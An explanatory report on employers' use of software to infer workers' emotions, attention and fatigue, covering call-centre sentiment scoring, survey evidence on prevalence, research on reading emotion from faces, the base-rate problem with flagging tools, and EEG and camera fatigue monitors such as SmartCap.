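# AI that infers what workers feel and think: evidence, law and safeguards

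## What does it mean to manage workers by their inferred mental states?

Employers have always measured what workers do, and some now also use software to estimate what workers feel or where their attention is while they work. The software might estimate, for example, whether a call-centre agent sounds empathetic or whether a lorry driver is getting drowsy. Such an estimate is an inferred mental state. Using software to assign an emotion from signals such as face, voice or text is usually called emotion recognition, though legal definitions of that term are narrower.

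Managing workers by their inferred mental states is one part of algorithmic management, in which software does all or some of a manager's work of assigning, monitoring, evaluating or disciplining people. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) uses a definition that includes software with or without artificial intelligence, so a plain scheduling program can qualify. Electronic monitoring means collecting data on workers by technical means, whether or not software then uses the data to make decisions. For example, a camera over a loading bay counts as electronic monitoring even if nobody watches the footage.

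### From a voice to a decision

At a company that uses software from NICE, a supplier to call centres, five steps lead from an agent's voice on a call to an action by her manager.

The first is the signal, here the recording of the call. Voice software typically computes features from the signal, quantities that it can compare across calls: pitch, loudness, speed, the length of pauses, and how often agent and caller talk over each other. A trained model then uses the features to estimate a state such as empathy. The software measures only a proxy, a quantity that stands in for what the employer wants to know, and scientists dispute whether the proxy tracks the state itself. *Recorded for Quality Assurance*, in the magazine Real Life, describes Cogito, a voice-analysis system that makes these inferences during the call. It shows the agent a coffee cup when she sounds sluggish and a heart when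 her customer sounds upset.

NICE's *Agent Behavior Insights Report* describes a report that scores agents' behaviour for supervisors, with a column headed "Be Empathetic" beside others for active listening and for taking ownership of the caller's problem. In the manual's worked example, an agent has earned 22 of 50 possible points for a behaviour, or 44 per cent, and the report shows a neutral white box. During a live call, the supervisor sees a smiley icon beside the phone number and can set an alert for any call that drops below a chosen sentiment threshold. According to NICE's *Real-Time Interaction Guidance for Supervisors*, the range of scores that counts as "improvement needed" depends on how the company using the product has configured it, so people choose the score at which an agent's gauge turns red.

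In the last step, managers act on what the system infers. NICE (2024) suggests that a supervisor who finds agents with "gaps in sentiment and behavior" coach them, then enrol them in a programme of games and prizes, and track the results. Other employers link the scores to pay. Union representatives in Britain told Pannini and Benassi (*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, 2026) that sentiment-related scores can change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40 per cent.

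The middle of this chain is harder to see in newer systems. In 2026 Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that handles wills and probate, often for recently bereaved people, began running every customer call through a tool built on an OpenAI model. The tool assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers a pass or a fail, according to *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), a bdnews24 article based on Guardian reporting. A large language model reaches its verdict through billions of internal numbers rather than a short list of named features such as pitch and pace, so a manager who wants to know why a call failed cannot simply look up the reason.

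### Four levels of monitoring

It helps to sort workplace monitoring by what the employer claims to know at the end of it.

The most familiar level of monitoring is output, such as parcels per hour. *AB 1883* (2026), a California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis of a workplace surveillance bill, reports that Amazon's warehouses keep a units-per-hour figure for each worker. The next level is behaviour, such as keystrokes, location and time away from a workstation. According to papers that Amazon workers filed with the US labour board, a worker who spends 30 minutes "off task", including bathroom trips, on one day in a rolling year gets a written warning, and one who spends 120 minutes off task in a single day can be dismissed.

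At the level above, software infers a mental state from bodily signals. The Californian committee describes employers who use webcams to capture eye movements, body movements and facial expressions, and judge from these whether staff are paying attention. Equitable Growth (2026), an American research organisation, notes that trucking companies use cameras in the cab to check whether drivers are watching the road or are distracted. Much of this is biometric data, meaning personal data produced by technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural traits.

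The last level is neural. The April 2026 text of the Californian bill defines neural data as information from measuring the activity of a worker's central or peripheral nervous system, and excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. The usual method is electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp or in the ear. Opponents said that some of the technologies named in the bill "conjure images from science fiction". The committee replied that companies already market and deploy workplace tools said to collect neural data.

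The same equipment can be used to record behaviour or to infer mental states. *Your boss is watching you* (Knowable Magazine, 2026) describes Patty, Burger King's headset chatbot, which tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you". That is a record of behaviour, and a recording of the shift would settle any dispute about it. Software that rated a cashier unfriendly from the same audio would be inferring a mental state. Similarly, software that counts keystrokes is monitoring behaviour until it uses their rhythm to estimate stress. Text is harder to classify because a transcript contains no bodily signal, yet software can still estimate a mood from it.

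Estimates of a worker's mental state, whether drawn from the body or the nerves, differ in kind from counts of output and behaviour, and they are harder to contest. Suppose a scanner log records a warehouse worker as off task for 31 minutes. She can dispute the number with facts that other people can check, such as a dead scanner battery or a supervisor's instruction to go to another aisle. A call-centre agent with a low empathy score can say that she felt for the caller, but there is no independent record of her feelings to check the score against, and the score has already replaced her own word as evidence.

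Workers sometimes do not know their own mental state. Tired people are often poor judges of how tired they are, so a fatigue detector could be right about a driver who sincerely believes he is alert. This is a good reason to want a detector, but it also makes a false positive (a flag when the state is absent) very hard to contest, because a drowsy driver might also insist that he is wide awake. The problem is greater with neural signals, because people can compose their faces and steady their voices but cannot observe their own brain rhythms.

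Supervisors have always judged attitude, and "you sounded cold on that call" was never easy to refute. A software score for attitude therefore differs less from a human boss's judgement than from a parcel count. Still, an agent can ask a supervisor which moment sounded cold, and a colleague can listen to it and disagree. With a software score, there may be nobody who can explain the result. Pannini and Benassi found that many call-centre managers had only a limited understanding of how the algorithms used to evaluate their own staff worked.

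### From the stopwatch to software

The Californian committee traces American employers' surveillance of their workers to 1855, when the detective agency that became Pinkerton was founded. Its agents infiltrated unions and watched workers whom employers considered a threat. Henry Ford timed his workers' motions on the factory floor with a stopwatch, and hired private investigators to find out whether the men had personal problems that could hinder their work. Employers were therefore interested in workers' inner condition long before the software existed.

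The cost of employing people to watch workers held such efforts back. Punch clocks recorded working time to the minute, closed-circuit cameras followed, and computer monitoring spread from the 1980s. By the end of the 1990s, call centres had combined these methods, using programs to route calls and set the pace, and software to record conversations. Scholars of the time wrote that the operator had "an assembly line in the head". But Pannini and Benassi point out that supervisors still made the judgements, based on a sample of calls. Software can now review every call. It has also moved from recording work to directing it. Employers use algorithms to allocate tasks, set shifts, assess performance, influence pay and recommend disciplinary measures, according to *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026).

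### How common it is

Surveys give very different answers, mostly because they ask different people about different things.

The most recent survey, a European Commission Flash Eurobarometer of opinion published in October 2026, covered small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies in the EU, but not the largest employers. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of these firms use AI or algorithmic management and another 21 per cent plan to. Ninety per cent say that people take the decisions, and 49 per cent do not trust such systems with decisions about staff.

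News reports disagree about what the survey's 36 per cent figure for performance monitoring measures. EUbusiness presents it as a share of all the firms interviewed, while The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) presents it as a share of the firms that already use the tools. The Brussels Times' reading fits the other figures better, because only 42 per cent of firms use the tools at all, so the 47 per cent reported for customer service, the most common use, cannot be a share of all firms. On that reading, about 15 per cent of the surveyed firms use the tools to monitor performance.

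The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found far higher numbers. Its survey, which the study by Milanez and colleagues used, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90 per cent reported at least one, compared with an average of 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan. A single tool was enough to count, even software that draws up the rota. These percentages understate how much the depth of use varies, since over three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 kinds, while most Japanese adopters used only one.

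The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) compared several European surveys. In the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, algorithmic management affected 42.3 per cent of workers, ranging from 27 per cent in Greece to 70 per cent in Denmark. A survey of enterprises in the same year found that only 14.5 per cent of firms used it. The surveys differ in wording and in whether they count workers or firms, so the gap between their results is little evidence of any real change in the workplace.

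None of these headline figures counts emotion recognition or brain monitoring. The closest items on the OECD's list are tools that monitor the "content or tone" of conversations, calls or emails, and tools that monitor fatigue or alertness. The share of yes answers for monitoring conversations and communications was 55 per cent in the United States, 8 per cent in Japan and 6 per cent in the European countries, according to TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement from the body that represents trade unions at the OECD. Even the American figure does not measure emotion scoring, since a firm that only searches emails for leaked documents would also answer yes.

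Pannini and Benassi come closest to a direct count of workers whose tone or mood a machine scores, though only in British call centres. In their November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers, 81.3 per cent of the agents in telecoms and finance were under constant voice recording. They write that the recording "typically includes sentiment analysis", so the share of agents whose tone or mood is scored could be lower than the share recorded.

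### What employers want, and what workers object to

Employers and their suppliers justify inferring workers' mental states on grounds of safety and wellbeing, service quality, fairness and productivity. *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, describes a hypothetical hospital where wearable monitors track heart rate and other signs of stress and fatigue and recommend when staff should take a break. The Co-op calls its tool a "key aspect of our quality assurance processes" and says that it helps clients get empathetic guidance, supports staff and makes no decisions. NICE's *The hard truths about agent soft skills and customer satisfaction* argues that software is fairer because it applies the same standard to every call, whereas chance and personal bias can skew an evaluation when a supervisor hears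 only a handful. Full coverage also makes it easier to spot recurring problems and training needs. On productivity, the Guardian reported that the Co-op uses its scores partly to raise sales, and 60 per cent of the managers in the OECD survey thought that algorithmic management had improved their own decisions.

Some workers object to how much is monitored. "You are being monitored absolutely every word that you say," one of the Co-op's staff told the Guardian, contrasting this with the occasional compliance check. Others object that they cannot see the rules. British call-centre workers told Pannini and Benassi of unexplained drops in their scores, and union representatives feared that the software gives lower scores to people with certain accents or puts neurodiverse colleagues at a disadvantage. Managers and suppliers typically said that the software analyses only the technical content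 of a call, but many of the representatives doubted this. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024), which studied interviews and Reddit posts from workers in a range of sectors, also reports worries about health, safety and privacy, and a lack of autonomy. Many workers also complain that employers consult them only after deciding to buy the software. The software itself may not be the main grievance. *Decentering Tech in the Datafied Work* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on interviews with 34 telecoms call-centre workers in Britain and Greece, who tended to "see through" the technology and trace their concerns to the business model, the organisation's culture and their relationship with their managers.

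## Can software read emotion from a face, a voice or text?

Software can learn to label faces and voices much as human observers would. Working out what a person feels is harder, but employers who score their staff often need software to do this, since an empathy score is useful only if it measures empathy. Researchers have tested emotion-reading software most thoroughly on faces. Developers build voice and text software in the same general way, so it has the same main problems.

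### How developers build a classifier

The developers of an emotion classifier, the trained model that turns a signal into a score, first decide what the scores will represent. Many use a short list of categories, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. These are the "basic" emotions of the American psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that people everywhere show them with the same facial expressions. Other developers use scales, most often valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how calm or worked up the person is). This choice limits what the software can report. If tiredness is not on the list, for example, the software has to label a tired face as something else.

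The developers then need examples labelled with emotions. According to *AI-Based Emotion Recognition* (Latif, Ali and colleagues, 2022), most systems learn from laboratory videos of actors simulating emotions. Developers can also collect ordinary recordings and pay people to label them. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) used a network trained on 247,292 clips of faces from YouTube. English speakers in India had labelled each clip with every emotion they thought applied.

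The system also needs features, such as the distance between the corners of the mouth. Engineers chose these by hand in older systems, but a neural network learns its own from the raw pixels or sound. During training, the network predicts the label of an example, compares its prediction with the annotators' answer, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly so that the next prediction will be closer. After very many rounds, the developers test the network on new examples. The accuracy they publish is usually the share of these examples for which the network's label matches the annotators' label.

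The finished classifier outputs numbers. Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, tested a face detector that gives each of seven emotions a probability and treats the remainder as "neutral". It produces readings continuously, so somebody has to decide how to summarise them for a manager. A common method is to average the readings over a few minutes and report the emotion with the highest score. When Kaur and colleagues did this for 15 office workers, "neutral" scored highest in every interval of the day for 11 of them. The researchers could see differences only after they discarded the neutral score.

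### Whose emotion does the label record?

Nobody in this process asks the person in the video how she feels, so the labels record perceived rather than felt emotion, as Latif and colleagues point out. Suppose a clip shows a shop assistant smiling at a rude customer. The annotators label it "joy", the network learns to answer "joy", and the accuracy test counts that answer as correct. A larger network or a million more clips would bring the software's answers closer to the annotators' labels, even if the annotators were wrong about how the shop assistant felt.

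Using actors does not solve this problem, because the label then records the emotion someone asked the actor to show. Actors also differ in how they show the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examines photographs of professionals posing in response to detailed scenarios that covered 13 kinds of emotion. Their facial expressions were moderately consistent and distinctive only for fear, happiness and surprise.

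Sometimes an employer only needs to know what emotion other people perceive in a worker. A call centre that wants to know whether callers will find an agent warm could reasonably use a model of how listeners hear voices, though it would need to check that the annotators hear voices as its own customers do. But a firm that uses the same score to decide whether the agent is stressed, disengaged or resentful needs to know what she feels, and the labels reflect her feelings only as far as strangers could hear them in her voice.

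Emotion is also hard to read from text, because a transcript leaves out tone and in many service jobs the employer helps decide what workers say. If an agent says "I'm so sorry to hear that" because it is in the script, a high empathy score for the transcript mostly shows that she followed the script. The gap between shown and felt emotion is likely to be widest in jobs that require people to put on a feeling, and these are the jobs where employers have most reason to buy the software.

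### Do angry people scowl?

If faces reliably showed feelings, observers' perceptions would be a good stand-in for what people feel. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on whether they do, concentrating on the six basic emotions. It covered studies of adults in many cultures, of infants and children, and of people blind from birth. The two main questions were how often people make the expected face when they have an emotion (reliability) and whether they make that face only when they have that emotion (specificity). Software that infers feelings from faces depends on both.

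Reliability was weak. The review draws on a pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected face in 19 per cent of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 15 to 25 per cent depending on the emotion. On these numbers, angry people scowl at most about one time in four. That is more often than chance would produce, so a scowl is some evidence of anger, but software that relied on scowls would miss most angry people.

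The review contains little evidence on specificity, because most studies never recorded how often people scowl when they are not angry. It does cite two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Both looked for the "Duchenne" smile, which reaches the eyes and which many psychologists took as a sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in one study and 25 of 119 in the other. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy he later said he had been.

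The textbook expressions appear more reliably when people pose them. Students in Canada, Gabon, China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States showed moderate to strong agreement on how to pose anger, fear and surprise. Barrett and colleagues take this as evidence of shared beliefs about what emotions look like, which may not match how faces move when people feel those emotions. If they are right, a classifier trained on actors' poses learns those shared beliefs.

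Observers also rely on context more than they realise. *Context Reconsidered* prints a close-up of a woman's face that seems to show one emotion on its own and another in the full photograph. She is the tennis player Serena Williams, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A webcam on a monitor captures something much more like the close-up than the full photograph.

Evidence from different cultures is mixed. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured spontaneous facial expressions during emotional events in small, remote societies. Studies of how people there interpret faces are more common. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for example, read the wide-eyed gasp that Westerners call fear as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* likewise reports little sign of universal recognition among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. By contrast,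 *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* reports that 21 of 28 kinds of facial expression had very similar meanings across the cultures studied. The disagreement may partly reflect how researchers ask the question. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* (2025) notes that when indigenous participants choose their own words for a face instead of picking from a list, they agree with other cultures only on how pleasant and how intense the feeling is. These studies concern how people interpret faces, so even perfect agreement would not show that the person making the expression felt the emotion.

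### The case for the defence

Defenders of the link between faces and feelings have two replies. The first is that the pooled figures show a reliable link. A later version of the pooled analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), reports an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones are counted too, and a correlation of 0.30 between the intensity of the reported feeling and the intensity of the expression. It concludes that the six emotions do not reliably come with their predicted faces. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It describes the association as up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and argues that it would have been larger if the analysis had included studies of amusement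 and studies that follow the same person over time.

A correlation of 0.30 between feeling and facial expression is a good result for a psychologist who wants to know whether the two are connected at all. But it means that differences in feeling account for about 9 per cent of the variation in expression (0.30 squared is 0.09), which gives an employer very little basis for judging one worker on one afternoon.

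The second reply is stronger. *Mapping the Passions*, which appeared alongside Barrett and colleagues' review, argues that testing six textbook faces can't show what faces can reveal. On this view, people have dozens of distinguishable emotions and blend them, so researchers should use large datasets and machine learning to find out which movements go with which feelings. The 2024 study takes this approach. Its lead author, Cowen, works at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-measuring software.

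Cowen and colleagues showed short, evocative videos to 1,332 people who took an English-language survey, mostly in North America and Europe, and to 61 people in Japan. Webcams recorded 45,231 reactions, and viewers chose from 34 emotions to report what they felt. When the researchers averaged the facial expressions of everyone who had watched a given video, the result predicted the average reported feeling well, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan.

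With a recording of only one viewer, the correlation with the average feeling fell to 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan, because people reacted so differently to the same video. This test compares one person's face with a whole group's feelings, so it is not quite the one an employer would want. Cowen and colleagues also compared people's faces with their own reports of their feelings, and found that about 70 per cent of what expression explained about those reports was particular to the person. They add that it is still difficult to say how accurately a face predicts a person's feelings, because nobody knows how consistently people report them.

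The researchers told participants to "Use your face expressively", an instruction they added after people in a pilot mentioned holding back their reactions. Employees also hold back at work, where no one tells them to be expressive. Several feelings that a manager would want to tell apart also shared the same facial pattern in the data, including sadness with anger, and joy with relief.

Averaging across the group worked in this study because many people were reacting to the same thing, so their individual quirks cancelled out and the common reaction remained. On an ordinary day, the members of a department are reacting to different things, such as their own emails, so the result doesn't show that an employer could safely measure the mood of a department instead of a person.

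### A test with office workers

Kaur and colleagues compared software's readings of workers' faces with the workers' own reports. Their 15 participants, mostly in research roles at a large technology company, each spent a normal working day with a webcam on top of the monitor and the face detector running. About every half hour, they noted in a diary what they were doing and how they felt. The researchers classified the diary entries and the detector's readings as positive, neutral or negative, then compared each entry with the reading for the five minutes before it, which gave 215 pairs.

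The detector's readings matched the diary entries in 35.4 per cent of cases. Random guesses would have matched about a third of the time, because the entries were spread fairly evenly over the three options. The same detector is about 87 per cent accurate by its developers' measure. Both figures can be right, because the developers' measure covers how well the detector labels faces, not how often it agrees with what people say they feel.

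The detector's most common mistake was to read a good mood as a neutral or bad one. Interviews the next day helped explain why. One participant, who is short and sits far from the screen, looks up at it, and the detector scored her raised eyes as anger. It scored another participant's yawns as surprise. A third suspected that his "contempt" readings came from glancing sideways whenever somebody walked past the office.

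The researchers then tried to improve the match. They first discounted any emotion that a person's face appeared to show nearly all day and looked only for spikes above that person's average, which raised agreement to just 36.3 per cent. Next they added data on mouse and keyboard activity and distance from the screen. If a worker was busy and leaning in, they changed a negative or neutral reading to a positive one, because participants had said they were usually content when absorbed in a task. Agreement rose to 58.6 per cent.

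That is a real gain, but it calls for caution. The researchers learned the rule partly from interviews with the same 15 people, so it might do worse with strangers. When they applied it to the usual "highest-scoring emotion" method, agreement dropped to 30.2 per cent. The improvement also came from recording behaviour. Software that counts busy typing as contentment relies little on the face, and an employer who trusted its results would be rewarding people for typing.

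Diaries are also imperfect records of feeling. One participant was thrilled to find a useful paper but forgot to write it down, although the detector had detected the surprise. Kaur and colleagues therefore treat the face and the diary as different signals and advise against replacing either with the other. Their study covered only one day, one company and one detector, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The kinds of error are more informative because they follow from how the software works.

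When the participants saw charts of their day, they judged 183 of the 215 data points, or 85 per cent, to be accurate. They were judging the activity log as well as the emotion labels, and most had expected the tool to be poor. Even so, people who had written down different feelings the day before found the charts convincing. This should worry anybody who plans to give such readings to managers, who would have no diary to compare them with.

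### Who the software misreads

Errors in reading emotion from faces can differ by race. For *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services. Both rated Black players as showing more negative emotions than white players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this gap closed as the smiles widened.

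Nobody knows what the players felt when the photographs were taken, so the study cannot measure how often either service was wrong. It shows that two people with equally broad smiles could get different scores. In a workplace that uses such a service, a Black employee would have to smile more than a white colleague to get the same friendliness rating. Other systems may not have this flaw. Cowen and colleagues checked the annotations in their study for racial bias and report finding none.

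Their study found a large cultural effect. A model fitted to American faces and feelings failed in Japan, where its predictions had a correlation of 0.01 with what viewers reported. The main reason was that expressions differed in intensity, with joy, disgust and amusement over 60 per cent more pronounced in North America and Europe. Once the researchers rescaled the expressions within each country, the correlation rose to 0.67. Japanese and American faces therefore seem to carry similar information at different intensities, although the Japanese sample had only 61 people.

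Rescaling by culture is harder at work than in a study, because an employer would have to sort its staff by background. It would also still misjudge anyone untypical of their group. The employer could instead measure each worker's own baseline. Kaur and colleagues did this and found that expressions the detector labelled as sadness were part of the normal working face of all nine women in their study, but not of most of the men. Without the baseline correction, the detector would have labelled the women as sad all day.

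Barrett and colleagues found at most weak evidence that people blind from birth produce the expected facial expressions, so a classifier built on those expressions has no good basis for judging a blind worker. The same problem would probably affect someone with facial palsy or a stammer, because the software compares them with people whose faces and voices move differently. This is a prediction from how classifiers learn, not a measured error rate. The same is true of British union representatives' fear that call-scoring software marks down certain accents and neurodiverse staff.

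### Have newer models closed the gap?

The detector that Kaur and colleagues tested is old by 2026 standards. It analysed only the face, with no information about the situation. A multimodal language model, which can process words, sound and images together, could detect that a caller has just made a joke, or that an agent's flat tone began after an hour of complaints. This approach is more promising than measuring the face alone more precisely. Barrett and colleagues expected that facial movements might become informative if software measured them together with their context, and context raised the match in the office study.

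Newer models may score higher on the usual test, but if annotators supply the answers, a higher score shows only that a model agrees with annotators more often. A speech model could go from 60 to 80 per cent agreement with listeners and be no better at telling which speakers were distressed. A model could also get better at detecting feelings without agreeing more with annotators. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* raises the possibility that sensitive cameras and stronger statistical methods could pick up facial patterns that people cannot see. Such a model might do better than human observers, but developers would need records of what people felt to train or check it. An employer who wants to know whether a product has become better at detecting feelings should therefore ask for results against workers' own reports, gathered in the same kind of job from people whose data was not used in training.

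### Why a good detector can still be wrong about most of the people it flags

Suppose an employer had a much better tool and used it to find distressed staff. Of 1,000 workers, 50 are distressed. The tool identifies 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others.

| | Distressed | Not distressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
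| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The tool flags 135 people, and only 40 of them, or about 30 per cent, are distressed. The false positives outnumber the true ones because far more people are not distressed than are. In general, if *p* is the share of workers who have the condition, *s* the share of those workers that the tool correctly flags, and *f* the share of the rest that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

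The rarer the condition, the smaller the share of flags that are right. With 10 distressed workers instead of 50, the same tool would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 99, so about 7 per cent of its flags would be right. Cutting false positives helps a great deal. If the tool wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of unaffected workers in the original example, about 81 per cent of its flags would be right. The missing research on specificity therefore matters a great deal, because nobody can work out *f* for a scowl detector without knowing how often people scowl when they are not angry.

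A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The tool in the table is right for 895 of 1,000 workers, so its supplier could truthfully advertise nearly 90 per cent accuracy, but a tool that never flagged anybody would be right for 950.

Whether 30 per cent is good enough depends on what the employer does with the flags. If it privately offers each flagged person support that they are free to ignore, reaching 40 people in trouble may justify 95 unnecessary offers. If it puts the flags in performance files, it has marked 95 people for a problem they don't have.

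Continuous monitoring also gives the software many chances to be wrong about each worker. If a tool wrongly flags 1 per cent of unaffected workers each day, and its errors on different days are independent, about 18 per cent of them would get at least one false flag in a month of 20 working days (1 − 0.99²⁰). That is about 173 of the 950 unaffected workers.

In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because their causes persist from day to day. The short woman in the office study, for example, will look up at her screen every day, so the software may keep misreading her. False flags would then fall on fewer people, and each of them would get more. A manager who saw "anger" beside the same name every day would probably take the repetition as proof that the person was angry.

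## What can brain and body sensors tell an employer?

Estimates of fatigue are easier to check than estimates of anger. Tired people react slowly and eventually miss signals, so researchers can compare a fatigue score with those lapses, which are firmer evidence than a diary or a stranger's opinion. There is also some experience from real workplaces, as mining companies have put brain sensors on truck drivers since at least 2012. Suppliers now offer similar sensors to offices to measure attention and stress, but it is much less clear how to tell whether those measurements are correct.

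### What the electrodes pick up

Brain cells signal to one another with tiny electrical currents. When large groups of cells near the brain's surface are active in sync, their combined voltage is just strong enough for electrodes on the skin to detect. An EEG is a recording of that voltage over time. In a clinic, a technician spreads electrodes over the whole scalp and puts conductive paste or gel under each one so the signal passes easily from skin to metal.

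SmartCap, a fatigue-monitoring headband for drivers, records two channels through dry conductive thread sewn into the band where it touches the forehead. *Psychophysiology of Monotonous Driving, Fatigue and Sleepiness in Train and Non-Professional Drivers*, a study of 63 train drivers and 30 other people, used 32 channels. Two channels on the forehead miss the back of the head, where alpha waves are usually strongest, and give software little to compare when checking whether a jump in voltage came from the brain. Dry contacts also lose the signal more easily than gelled ones.

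The forehead is a convenient place to record EEG because it has no hair, but it is close to the eyes and facial muscles. Each eyeball carries a small electric charge, so a blink sends a slow wave across the forehead that can be larger than the brain's own signal. Frowning, talking and chewing add fast activity. In *SmartCap Validation*, Bongers (2015) circulated an assessment of the SmartCap headband by sleep researchers at the University of Chile. He was then chief technology officer of EdanSafe, which made the headband. The researchers found that SmartCap filters out much of the activity below about 2 cycles per second, which also removes most of the blinks. They warned that facial muscles could still distort forehead recordings, and that chewing gum was a particular problem because the disturbance is continuous. In Geotab's *SmartCap*, a listing on a marketplace for vehicle fleets, the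 supplier nevertheless claims that EEG is unaffected by "behaviour".

Dry electrodes are getting better. Bennett (2026), in *Design and validation of a modular smart headband with embroidered electrodes*, tested six textile electrodes on ten healthy people and got results comparable to those of a commercial system with wet sponges. The tasks were simple, such as opening and closing the eyes or noticing an odd sound in a series, and even a clean signal still has to be interpreted.

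### From brain waves to a fatigue score

Software cuts the recording into short windows and removes whatever looks like a blink or a muscle twitch. It then measures the signal's power in several frequency bands. Theta waves have roughly 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha waves 8 to 13 and beta waves 13 to 30. Beta is relatively strong in people who are alert and busy. Alpha grows when they relax or close their eyes, and theta tends to grow as they become drowsy.

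A common fatigue index divides the slower bands by the faster one:

fatigue index = (theta + alpha) / beta

Suppose a driver starts his shift with 6 units of theta power, 9 of alpha and 10 of beta. Adding theta to alpha and dividing by beta gives an index of 1.5. Four hours later the figures are 8, 12 and 8, and the index has risen to 2.5, a rise the software treats as fatigue. Some attention indices are the inverse of this one, beta divided by the sum of alpha and theta, so a product that reports both "fatigue" and "focus" may be reporting one measurement twice.

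Now suppose the same driver chews gum. If his jaw muscles add 5 units to the beta band, the index drops back to about 1.5, and he looks as fresh as he did at the start of the shift. Resting his eyes for a moment raises alpha, which raises the index and makes him look more tired.

Researchers also differ on which way they expect the bands to move. *Mind the road* (2025), a driving-simulator study, started from the hypothesis that alpha and beta would both be higher when drivers were less vigilant. If both rise, the index may hardly change.

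Other systems train a classifier to recognise the pattern instead of using a fixed ratio. *Improving EEG-Based Driver Fatigue Classification Using Sparse-Deep Belief Networks* describes one trained on recordings of 43 people during a monotonous simulated drive. It classifies brain activity as either "fatigue" or "alert". Like an emotion classifier, it depends on its training examples, and a volunteer's brain activity in a driving simulator may differ from a miner's at four in the morning.

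### Eyelids, heartbeat and sweat

Cameras are a more common way than headbands to detect tired drivers, according to *Smart digital systems for improving workers’ safety and health*, a 2024 case study commissioned by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The standard camera measure is PERCLOS, the share of time for which the eyes are at least 80 per cent closed. A driver whose eyes are that far closed for 9 seconds of a minute has a PERCLOS of 15 per cent. Ordinary blinks are too short to add much, so a high figure usually means slow blinks or drooping lids.

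A camera doesn't have to touch the driver, and chewing gum doesn't affect it. But sunglasses, glare or a glance down at the instruments can mislead it, and it may misjudge someone whose eyelids naturally droop. According to the SmartCap listing, rival technologies also raise the alarm only once a person has fallen asleep. Camera suppliers are trying to warn drivers sooner. *AI-Powered Monitor Aims to Catch Driver Drowsiness Earlier* (Raczon, 2026) describes a dashcam from the fleet-technology company Teletrac Navman that now tracks very small eye movements for this purpose.

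PERCLOS records behaviour, so a worker can also contest it more easily than a recording of brain waves, which few managers could interpret. If the employer keeps the video clip, the driver and his manager can watch it together and perhaps see that he was looking down at a gauge.

Wristbands and chest straps estimate stress indirectly, from the heart and the skin. Heart-rate variability is how much the time between heartbeats varies. A relaxed person's heart speeds up and slows down slightly with each breath, but under stress the beats usually become more evenly spaced. Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become active, because sweat conducts electricity. *Assessment of Construction Workers’ Spontaneous Mental Fatigue* lists skin response among the non-invasive signs of a worker's mental state.

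Both measures give some information about how aroused the body is, but very little about whether a feeling is pleasant. Climbing stairs, a hot warehouse, coffee, a fever and good news can all change them, so a wristband could not distinguish a frightened nurse from one who has just run down a corridor. To learn anything useful about stress, an employer would at least need to know what the worker was doing at the time and what readings are normal for her.

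### SmartCap in mines and trucks

SmartCap has the longest record of these workplace products. The mining company Anglo American provided two test sites and A$2 million for trials, according to CRCA's *Thinking caps save drowsy drivers*. Wenco, a mining-technology firm owned by Hitachi Construction Machinery, bought the business in 2021, when Mining Technology reported more than 5,000 users. In 2026, Wenco was still marketing the headband and Geotab still listed it for vehicle fleets. Wenco's *EU OSHA Case Study* (2025) confirms that SmartCap is the unnamed headband in the EU agency's study.

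The headband sends a fatigue level, from 1 (fully alert) to 5 (asleep), to a display in the cab. The driver gets the first warnings and can take a break or change posture. If he stays at level 4 for two minutes, an alarm goes to the employer, whose policy determines the response, such as ordering the driver to pull over.

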